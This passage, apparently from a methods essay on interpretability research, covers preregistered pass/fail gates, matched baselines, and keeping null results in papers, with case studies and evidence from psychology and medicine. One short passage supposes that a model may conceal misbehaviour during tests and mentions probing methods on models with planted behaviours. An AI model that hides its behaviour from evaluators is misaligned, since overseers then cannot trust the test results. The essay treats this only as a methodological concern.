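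Neither version passed. In the first experiment, the model solved 10 problems with the real error information and 12 with a placebo without error content. In the second, it solved 8 with the real training, 8 with no extra training and 10 after training on mismatched errors. Under İşcan's rule, if the real information had beaten the baseline but not the placebo, the gain would have counted as an effect of the prompt's form, not its content. Steering studies draw a similar distinction by comparing the effect of steering along a direction first with no steering and then with a matched null.

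These gates are fairly rough. The signal gate is passed if three problems are solved only with the real information and none only with the baseline, but chance would produce a split that one-sided one time in eight. If the true advantage were five problems, the measured advantage would fall below the five-problem threshold roughly half the time. İşcan committed in advance to describing small shortfalls as "failed to confirm" and never as "refuted", which is the right reading for a study of this size.

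A gate for accepting results can look much stricter than it is if there is no baseline to compare it with. In one project, researchers decoded facts from the activations of Qwen2.5-1.5B and accepted a fact only if at least two independent chains of other facts in a large database supported it. For people's native languages, all 55 accepted facts were correct. The researchers then guessed "French" for everyone. Of the 63 guesses that passed the gate, 88.9% were correct. Most of the apparent success came from how common French was among the people whose facts could pass. When the researchers compared all six types of fact with constant guesses, none met their criteria.

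The baseline also has to match the size of the search. The same researchers looked for single neurons linked to 13 programming expressions, and for each expression they found one that easily beat 500 random directions. But they had searched about 396,000 candidates. When they gave the random baseline an equally wide search, the neurons did only 0.7 to 1.8 times as well as the baseline.

Some conditions fixed in advance are impossible to fail. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) set four numerical conditions for a complete explanation of a small transformer. Two of them required a correlation above 0.99 between the predicted and measured effects of intervening on the model's components. The original prediction method gave correlations between −0.63 and 0.59, so McCann replaced it with one that is mathematically guaranteed to match the measured effects almost exactly. A third condition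 compared the model's weights with a description built from those same weights.

McCann calls these passes trivial and treats only the fourth condition, on behaviour, as a real test of this model. The model missed that condition's limit by a factor of 1.74. When McCann applied the conditions across separately trained models, where they could fail, the correlations were only 0.52 to 0.69. A plan should therefore fix the method as well as the number, and the researcher should check that a wrong explanation would fail the conditions.

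A gate can also reject too much. When Aamir and Bin Adil searched individual attention heads, the best head in Qwen2.5-7B had an AUROC of 0.840. This exceeded a threshold of 0.821 that accounted for the whole search, but not a second threshold of 0.924 that they had carried over from a different analysis. The formula for the second threshold works badly when shuffled labels occasionally produce extreme scores. Qwen2.5-3B passed by 0.006, with three scattered heads that the researchers consider noise. They kept the original verdicts and reported the results under the better rule alongside them.

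### Objections

Gate thresholds are arbitrary, which is the most common complaint about them, but fixing one in advance still prevents researchers from moving it to fit the result. A direction with an AUROC of 0.70 is not meaningfully different from one with 0.69, and the Llama direction would have failed with a threshold of 0.72. Researchers should therefore publish the measured value along with the verdict, so that readers can apply a different threshold. Tomek and colleagues similarly think equivalence bounds should depend on the context, as long as researchers state and justify them.

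Gates also discard real but small effects. The weak directions in Aamir and Bin Adil's smaller models may well carry some information about whether the model will give in. How much this matters depends on the purpose of the study. A change of one percentage point in a gambling task may be too small to explain anything, but it matters a great deal if a model used by millions of people becomes dangerous in one conversation in 1,000. A gate for such a behaviour needs a much lower threshold and much more data. At that rate, it takes about 3,000 independent conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

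A behavioural gate is the wrong choice when researchers have an independent reason to suspect concealment. It would have stopped Anthropic from steering Claude Sonnet 4.5, which never misbehaved in the original tests. In such a case, researchers can apply the gate to the method instead, for example by requiring that it first reveal a planted behaviour in another model.

Meyer objects that testing in a fixed order prevents researchers from gaining knowledge, and that the order is arbitrary. The FDA agrees that researchers often can't tell beforehand which order is best. The problem is less serious for the studies discussed here, because explaining a behaviour presupposes that it exists. Whether probing should come before steering is less clear, since steering sometimes works where decoding fails. A researcher who is unsure could divide the 5% significance level between the two tests instead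 of putting one first.

Researchers can keep exploring the data after a failed gate, as long as they label the work as exploratory and test any new claims on new data. The objection that gates hamper exploration would be the most serious one if a failed gate prevented this. The FDA takes the same view of failed drug trials. RAPS, an organisation for regulatory professionals, quotes the FDA's draft guidance as saying that later analyses may help to generate hypotheses but "do not yield definitive results". *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026) goes further and states in advance that no secondary analysis can change the study's verdict.

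*Not One Belief* (2026) reports exploration after a failed gate. The researchers predicted that, after misleading persuasion, a direction in a model's activations would show whether its answers were correct better than its stated confidence did. They also predicted that persuasion would raise stated confidence. The direction's advantage was too small and uncertain to pass the gate, and stated confidence fell. Their plan allowed them to continue without a surviving hypothesis, and they noticed that the two measures responded to different parts of the user's message. They labelled this and almost everything else in the paper exploratory, and preregistered two later studies. Xun also continued after three failed gates, using each failure to design the next stage without lowering any thresholds.

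New data are usually much cheaper to collect from a language model than from a drug trial, so requiring a second test is reasonable. After the first study did not meet its behavioural condition, Shan designed a new one with 36 candidate effects and a behavioural condition for each. Five candidates passed on the first set of data. Only one passed again on a second set that Shan had kept sealed. Of the other four, two no longer met the behavioural condition, and two met it but missed the corrected significance threshold.

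## Keeping null results on the record

Readers can't judge Shan's one confirmed effect without knowing about the 35 candidates that failed and the earlier study that stopped at its gate. Fixing conditions in advance makes it harder to call a failure a success, but researchers can still leave the failure out of the paper. Preventing that omission requires a second norm, the preserved null, which keeps a null result in the report under its original hypothesis, whatever later analyses find.

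### What preserving a null involves

Suppose the study of rain and betting fails its gate. The researcher looks at the activations anyway, tries 20 steering settings and finds one that changes the bets. The abstract could then begin in either of these ways:

> We find a direction for rain in a language model's activations and show that it controls how much risk the model takes.

> We predicted that a language model would accept more risky bets after stories about rain. Any increase was too small to matter (1 percentage point, 90% interval −4 to 6). In exploratory work, one of 20 steering settings changed the bets. We have not yet tested that setting on new stories.

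The second version preserves the null result by stating the original hypothesis and the verdict on it in the abstract, which is all that many readers read, and by labelling the steering as exploratory in the sentence that reports it. A paper that mentions the null only in its limitations section has technically disclosed it, but most readers will be left with the account in the first version.

The researcher also shouldn't reuse the test data. Guessing gets 60 or more of 100 test prompts right about 3% of the time. If a probe fails and the researcher tries 20 more on the same prompts, all independent and no better than guessing, the best one will reach 60 about 44% of the time, and readers can't tell from its score how many probes came before it.

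Even a later success on new data doesn't cancel the failure. Suppose the first study, with 400 stories per condition, found that the model accepted 20% of bets after sun and 21% after rain. A second study of the same size finds 20% and 27%, which is a significant difference (p = 0.02). Someone who reads only the second study will think that rain raises the rate by 7 points, and can't rule out a 10-point rise, which the researcher originally considered important. Pooling the studies gives a rise of 4 points (p = 0.053), with a 90% interval of about 1 to 7, which rules out a 10-point rise.

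Researchers can still ask why a test failed, as Luo and colleagues did with their scrambled controls, without changing the verdict, which records the result of the test they had planned. Their explanation is a new claim that needs its own test.

### The path not taken

*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) kept a null result on the record through three rounds of experiments. The experiments tested whether a model that chooses one of two paths also represents the path it rejects. Each puzzle described a small network of states in words. Actions A and B led to separate branches with rewards at the end, and the model had to answer with the letter of the better action.

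Sion examined a model's activations only if the model first did well enough on the puzzles. Qwen3-4B did not qualify, as it chose correctly in only 9 of 16 easy puzzles. Gemma-4-31B qualified by solving 60 of 60 easy puzzles and 48 of 60 harder ones.

The probe had to pick out the second state on the rejected branch from six candidates. Sion tested it on pairs of puzzles in which that branch differed, and counted a pair as a success only if the probe got both right. Independent guesses would both be right 1/6 × 1/6 of the time, or 2.8%. The probe also had to beat four baselines, the strongest of which used no activations, only seven features of the prompt's text and the model's choice of A or B.

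The probe had already done worse than the text baseline on development data, scoring 0.030 against 0.156. But the plan ruled out changing the method at that point, so Sion ran the original probe on the sealed test set. It succeeded on about 6 of the 293 pairs (0.020), compared with about 57 (0.195) for the text baseline. Sion closed the hypothesis as "not met" and did not use the test set again.

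Either the activations didn't contain the information in a readable form, or the probe couldn't read it. Exploratory checks on the development data suggested that the probe was at fault, because it couldn't reliably identify even states that the prompt named on the chosen branch. The probe represented each candidate by a fixed vector for its label, regardless of the puzzle. When Sion instead used the activations recorded as the model processed each label, the success rate on pairs rose to 0.688.

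A probe could produce this apparently positive result without any information about the rejected path. Only two states lay at the relevant depth, one on each branch, so a probe that identified the state on the chosen branch could name the other by elimination. Elimination scored 0.818. Sion had already written a plan for a new confirmatory test but dropped it before generating the data. A larger sample would not have helped, because the design couldn't distinguish the two explanations.

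Sion then redesigned the puzzles. The rejected branch now split into two continuations, one leading to a reward and the other to a dead end, and the two puzzles in a pair swapped which continuation led to the reward. The model's choice and the list of labels stayed the same. In the main version, the swapped lines came late in the prompt, so the activations for the two competing labels were also identical in both puzzles. A decoder given only the choice and these activations must give the same answer for both puzzles. Since the correct answer changes, the decoder can't be right more than half the time. To do better, a probe would need information from the activations just before the model's answer.

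The first statistical test for these puzzles was wrong. It counted a pair as a success if both answers were right, and assumed that a guessing probe would do this 25% of the time. But a probe that always picks different continuations for the two puzzles, choosing at random which gets which, will get both right half the time and both wrong half the time. In simulations of this case, the test gave a false positive every time. Before recording any activations, Sion switched to accuracy on individual puzzles, which is 50% for a guessing probe however its answers are related.

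The redesigned study also had a positive control, which required the probe to identify a state on the chosen branch at least 80% of the time. The probe's accuracy was only 39.9% at first, so Sion classified its failure on the rejected branch as inconclusive. With more data and a different layer, its accuracy rose to 88.6%. The probe also correctly identified which continuation lay on the chosen branch 75.6% of the time, compared with 52.1% for the rejected branch (p = 0.18).

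| Round | Status | Probe | Comparison | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original probe, sealed test | Confirmatory | 0.020 of pairs | 0.195 for the text baseline | Not met |
| New probe, same kind of puzzle | Exploratory | 0.688 of pairs | 0.818 for elimination | Design can't answer the question |
| Redesigned puzzles | Exploratory | 0.521 of puzzles | 0.500 for guessing | Not detected |

If Sion had replaced 0.020 with 0.688, he or she could have claimed that Gemma represents the path it doesn't take. Readers would not have learned that this score could have come entirely from the path Gemma does take. Nor would they have learned that the original probe was barely sensitive to the labels, so its failure is little evidence about Gemma.

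The final result doesn't show that Gemma ignores the rejected path, because its 95% interval, from 0.480 to 0.557, is compatible with a weak signal. When the swapped lines came earlier in the prompt, the probe reached 0.703, which Sion also reports as exploratory. Sion decided against another confirmatory test because, if the true advantage were only about 2 points, even 600 groups of puzzles would give only a 35% chance of detecting it. The study covers one model and one kind of puzzle. Only procedure kept the test data sealed, so readers have to trust that nobody broke the seal.

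### A result produced during a halt

In *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development*, Lam-Muir (2026) trained a small model to follow chains of relations, much as someone might work out who employs a friend's sister. The aim was to test whether a probe could find the answer in the activations before the model could give it. An early run produced a complete analysis, including a p-value, but a faulty check had allowed it to go ahead during an explicit halt. Lam-Muir permanently withdrew the attractive result and rebuilt the experiment with an independent set of questions.

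This strictness is justified even if the numbers were sound, because researchers who can decide whether a violation matters after seeing the results will be tempted to discard the disappointing runs and keep the others. The new experiment also came out positive. The probe identified the answer 5.6% of the time, compared with 2.5% for both guessing and an untrained model (p = 0.013). Lam-Muir insists that this does not rehabilitate the first run, so readers should count only one success. That success is weak, since a baseline based on answer frequency scored 4.8%.

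Lam-Muir also kept a classification that was plainly wrong. The plan included a program for classifying learning curves, and it labelled one of them a "distributed climb", even though the model never answered more than 3 of 40 questions correctly and ended at zero. Lam-Muir reported the label because the plan required it, but based the interpretation on the raw curve and explained how a few lucky answers had caused the error.

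Another planned analysis produced no result. Lam-Muir wanted to track the probe's accuracy during training, using only questions that the model still got wrong. Questions dropped out as the model improved, so the curve would have mixed changes in the activations with changes in the questions. Lam-Muir considered five ways of getting a number anyway, such as smoothing the curve or shortening the time window, but rejected all of them in advance and judged the analysis "not cleanly evaluable". This is not a null result, because no valid test took place, but it belongs on the record for similar reasons, since another researcher may otherwise try the same design and publish the curve.

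### Evidence from psychology and medicine

Nobody has measured how many null results interpretability researchers leave out, but there is some evidence from other sciences. *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* reports that 98% of antidepressant trials with positive results were published, but only 48% of those with negative results.

Registered reports are meant to prevent this. A journal reviews the plan for a study and agrees to publish the paper before anyone knows the results. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 standard papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the standard papers and 44% of the registered reports.

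The 96% figure is suspicious even without the comparison. If studies detect real effects 80% of the time, no more than 80% of hypotheses should find support, even if psychologists test only true ones. Reaching 96% would require almost perfect theories and very large samples. Part of the excess may come from Scheel and colleagues counting partial support as positive, and some probably comes from failed hypotheses that were never published.

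Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, found a similar contrast in medicine. They examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the same US institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, only 2 (8%) did. Researchers had registered all of the later trials but none of the earlier ones before publication, and registration meant declaring the main outcome in advance.

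In 12 of the 25 later trials, the treatment significantly improved some measure of heart health other than the main outcome. If the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome afterwards, they could have reported a success in nearly half of the trials, not far from the 57% of the earlier period.

Testing many groups of patients can produce a false positive, just as testing many outcomes can. The ISIS-2 trial (1988) showed that aspirin saves lives after a suspected heart attack. As a warning to readers, its investigators also divided the patients by star sign, and aspirin appeared slightly harmful for those born under Gemini or Libra. If a drug does nothing, testing it separately in 12 star signs gives a 46% chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level. Testing many layers of a model carries the same risk, and a false finding about layer 18 is harder to recognise because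 it sounds much more plausible than one about Libras.

None of these comparisons proves that registration caused the difference. Psychologists may choose registered reports for hypotheses they already doubt, and the two groups of papers differ in topics and authors. Kaplan and Irvin decline to draw a causal conclusion. They point out that ordinary care for heart patients may have improved since 2000, which would make it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit, and that the institute was more involved in running the later trials.

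In *Registered reports*, Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot (2019) compared registered and unregistered papers over 17 years in a single parapsychology journal, which had introduced an early form of registered report in the 1970s. Using one journal reduced the problem of differing topics, and they found what they call circumstantial evidence that the format reduced questionable practices. The registered and unregistered papers still differed in authorship.

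A closer comparison found less encouraging results for ordinary preregistration, in which researchers record a plan but no journal promises to publish the outcome. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) matched 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 non-preregistered studies on related topics from the same years. The average share of positive results was almost identical, at 69% in the preregistered studies and 68% in the others. The preregistered studies did have larger samples, with a median of 216 participants against 116, and more of them had calculated the sample size they needed in advance (55% against 23%).

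These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Scheel and colleagues. Van den Akker and colleagues counted every hypothesis they could find instead of only the first in each paper, and they excluded registered reports. They could also examine only published papers, so they missed any preregistered nulls that were never published. Writing down a plan plausibly does less to preserve nulls than having a journal agree to publish them. But researchers who preregister may also differ from those who don't, for instance by being more conscientious, so this comparison can't settle the matter either.

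Papers that report failures can still be interesting. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers compared 29 registered reports with 57 standard papers on similar topics. They rated the registered reports higher for rigour and about the same for novelty and creativity.

### The critics of preregistration

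Szollosi and colleagues (2020), in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?*, argue that a statistical test is only as informative as the connection between the statistical model and the theory behind it. In their view, preregistration won't repair a weak connection, and they see little reason to expect it to lead researchers to better theories.

Sion's study partly supports the critics of preregistration. Its first plan was detailed, with four baselines and a sealed test set, yet it used a target that a probe could infer by elimination. Preregistration didn't reveal this flaw, but it gave Sion a clear failure to explain, and the search for an explanation exposed the flaw. *Preregistration is hard, and worthwhile* defends the practice on similarly modest grounds, as a way to separate planned from unplanned research. Lakens (2025) is less patient with the critics and thinks most of their objections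 already have answers.

Rubin (2020), in *Does Preregistration Improve the Interpretability and Credibility of Research Findings?*, questions whether readers need to know what researchers originally planned if the final paper gives clear reasons for its hypotheses and methods. Rubin (2026), in *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach*, adds a statistical argument. If a researcher runs 20 tests and reports only the one that succeeded, many statisticians would count all 20, which gives an error rate of 64% if the tests are independent. Rubin prefers to base the error rate only on the claim in the paper, which concerns a single hypothesis, so the rate is still 5%. Rubin compares this with testing 20 athletes for drugs, where reporting only one positive result doesn't make that result less accurate.

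The comparison works for athletes because one athlete's result is not evidence of another's guilt. But researchers who try 20 steering settings are usually looking for support for a single broader conclusion, such as that the model uses a representation of the weather. Rubin accepts that hidden nulls can mislead in such cases. If green jelly beans are linked to acne but 19 other colours are not, a paper that reports only the green ones gives a false impression of whether jelly beans cause acne. On Rubin's account, leaving out results misleads only if they are relevant to the claim and count as evidence that there is no effect. A null result for some other sweet would not matter, and neither would one from a study too small to detect anything.

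By this standard, the behavioural null from 400 stories per condition clearly belongs in a paper claiming that a representation of the weather drives the model's betting. The case for reporting nulls from small studies is less clear. A null with 50 stories per condition should lower the probability of a 10-point effect only from 50% to about 45%. Ten such nulls from independent studies would lower it to less than 15%, but nobody can combine them if each researcher decides their own is too weak to report.

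Rubin also points out that readers can't tell from a plan whether a researcher tried two departures from it and reported only the one that worked. Rubin would rather rely on critical readers, who might ask why a study of jelly beans tested only green ones. But readers can think of missing colours more easily than 319 missing combinations of layer, position and strength.

Researchers often depart from their preregistered plans. *Null and Noteworthy*, The Transmitter's neuroscience newsletter, reports that Peter Clayson's team found 385 preregistered studies and registered reports in brain-wave research, of which 92 had led to published papers. Only 15 of the 92 followed their plans completely. On average, the papers matched 60% of what the researchers had registered. Clayson doesn't think this indicates fraud, and suspects that busy researchers don't bother to report small changes. Some of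 the other 293 studies may be unfinished, but some may be nulls that nobody wrote up. Emily Jones, a neuroscientist who was not on the team, suggests that researchers should at least add unpublished nulls to the original registration.

Even a paper that recommends preregistration can misreport its own. *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable* (Protzko et al., 2023) reported that new findings replicated well when researchers used rigorous methods, including preregistration. *Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the paper in 2024, partly because the paper described its analyses as preregistered when the plan had not covered those behind its main claim. The authors accepted that these statements were incorrect but disputed the journal's other concerns. A claim of preregistration therefore protects readers only if someone checks it against the plan.

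### Auditing interpretability papers

Interpretability has few conventions for what a paper must disclose. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, looked at how papers support causal claims, such as the claim that certain components produce a behaviour. These claims depend on assumptions, for example that copying activations from one prompt to another doesn't activate a dormant pathway, which would hide the behaviour's normal cause. Of ten well-known papers, none had a section stating such assumptions or included a test that could have shown the causal claim to be false. Eight at least partly treated a good score, such as a large effect from an intervention, as if it established the cause.

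Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, so these figures don't describe the whole field. A larger audit of 30 papers also found no sections on assumptions, but this adds almost no evidence because the two coders read only titles, abstracts and basic publication details, where such a section would not appear. The coders also disagreed about whether 13 of the 30 papers disclosed any assumptions.

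Their proposal is more useful than their counts. Under it, authors would say in the abstract whether they are making a causal claim and name the strategy that supports it. In the main text, they would list their assumptions, give a test or possible finding that would count against each one, and explain how their conclusions would change if that assumption failed. This would also help keep null results on the record. If researchers studying betting say beforehand that equal bets in rain and sun would count against their explanation, they can't easily treat equal bets as a sign that the effect is hidden.

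Some null results don't fit into any paper. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) propose a public platform for negative results, replications and criticism, which researchers could update at any time. They describe two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism. A third study later found that both were partly right but had used methods that made them impossible to compare. Researchers already discuss such problems on chat servers and social media, where outsiders rarely find the discussions and posts may disappear. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that the platform would need active users, and they warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour.

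AI agents could do some of the checking. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built MechEvalAgent, which reads an interpretability project's paper, inspects its data and runs its code. They tested it on 30 projects, 20 by AI agents and 10 by people. It caught 67 of the 87 failures that human reviewers found, and 51 more that they missed. More than 90% of the projects had at least one problem with reproducibility, such as missing files or code that didn't run. When the system couldn't run the code, or could read only the report, its agreement with the human reviewers fell from over 80% to about 45% on average.

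These numbers probably overstate the system's performance somewhat. Each project had only one human reviewer, and all three reviewers co-wrote the paper. Bai and colleagues also ran the system three times and counted a failure if any run reported one, which gave the system more chances to find problems than the reviewers had.

The system can compare a project's plan with its code and report, so it could notice if researchers quietly replaced a failed method with one that worked. But the human projects often had no separate plan, and Bai and colleagues had to reconstruct their goals from the finished papers. If the authors had removed a failed hypothesis from the paper, the reconstructed plan would omit it too. A human or AI reviewer needs a plan the authors wrote before they knew the results to find a missing null.
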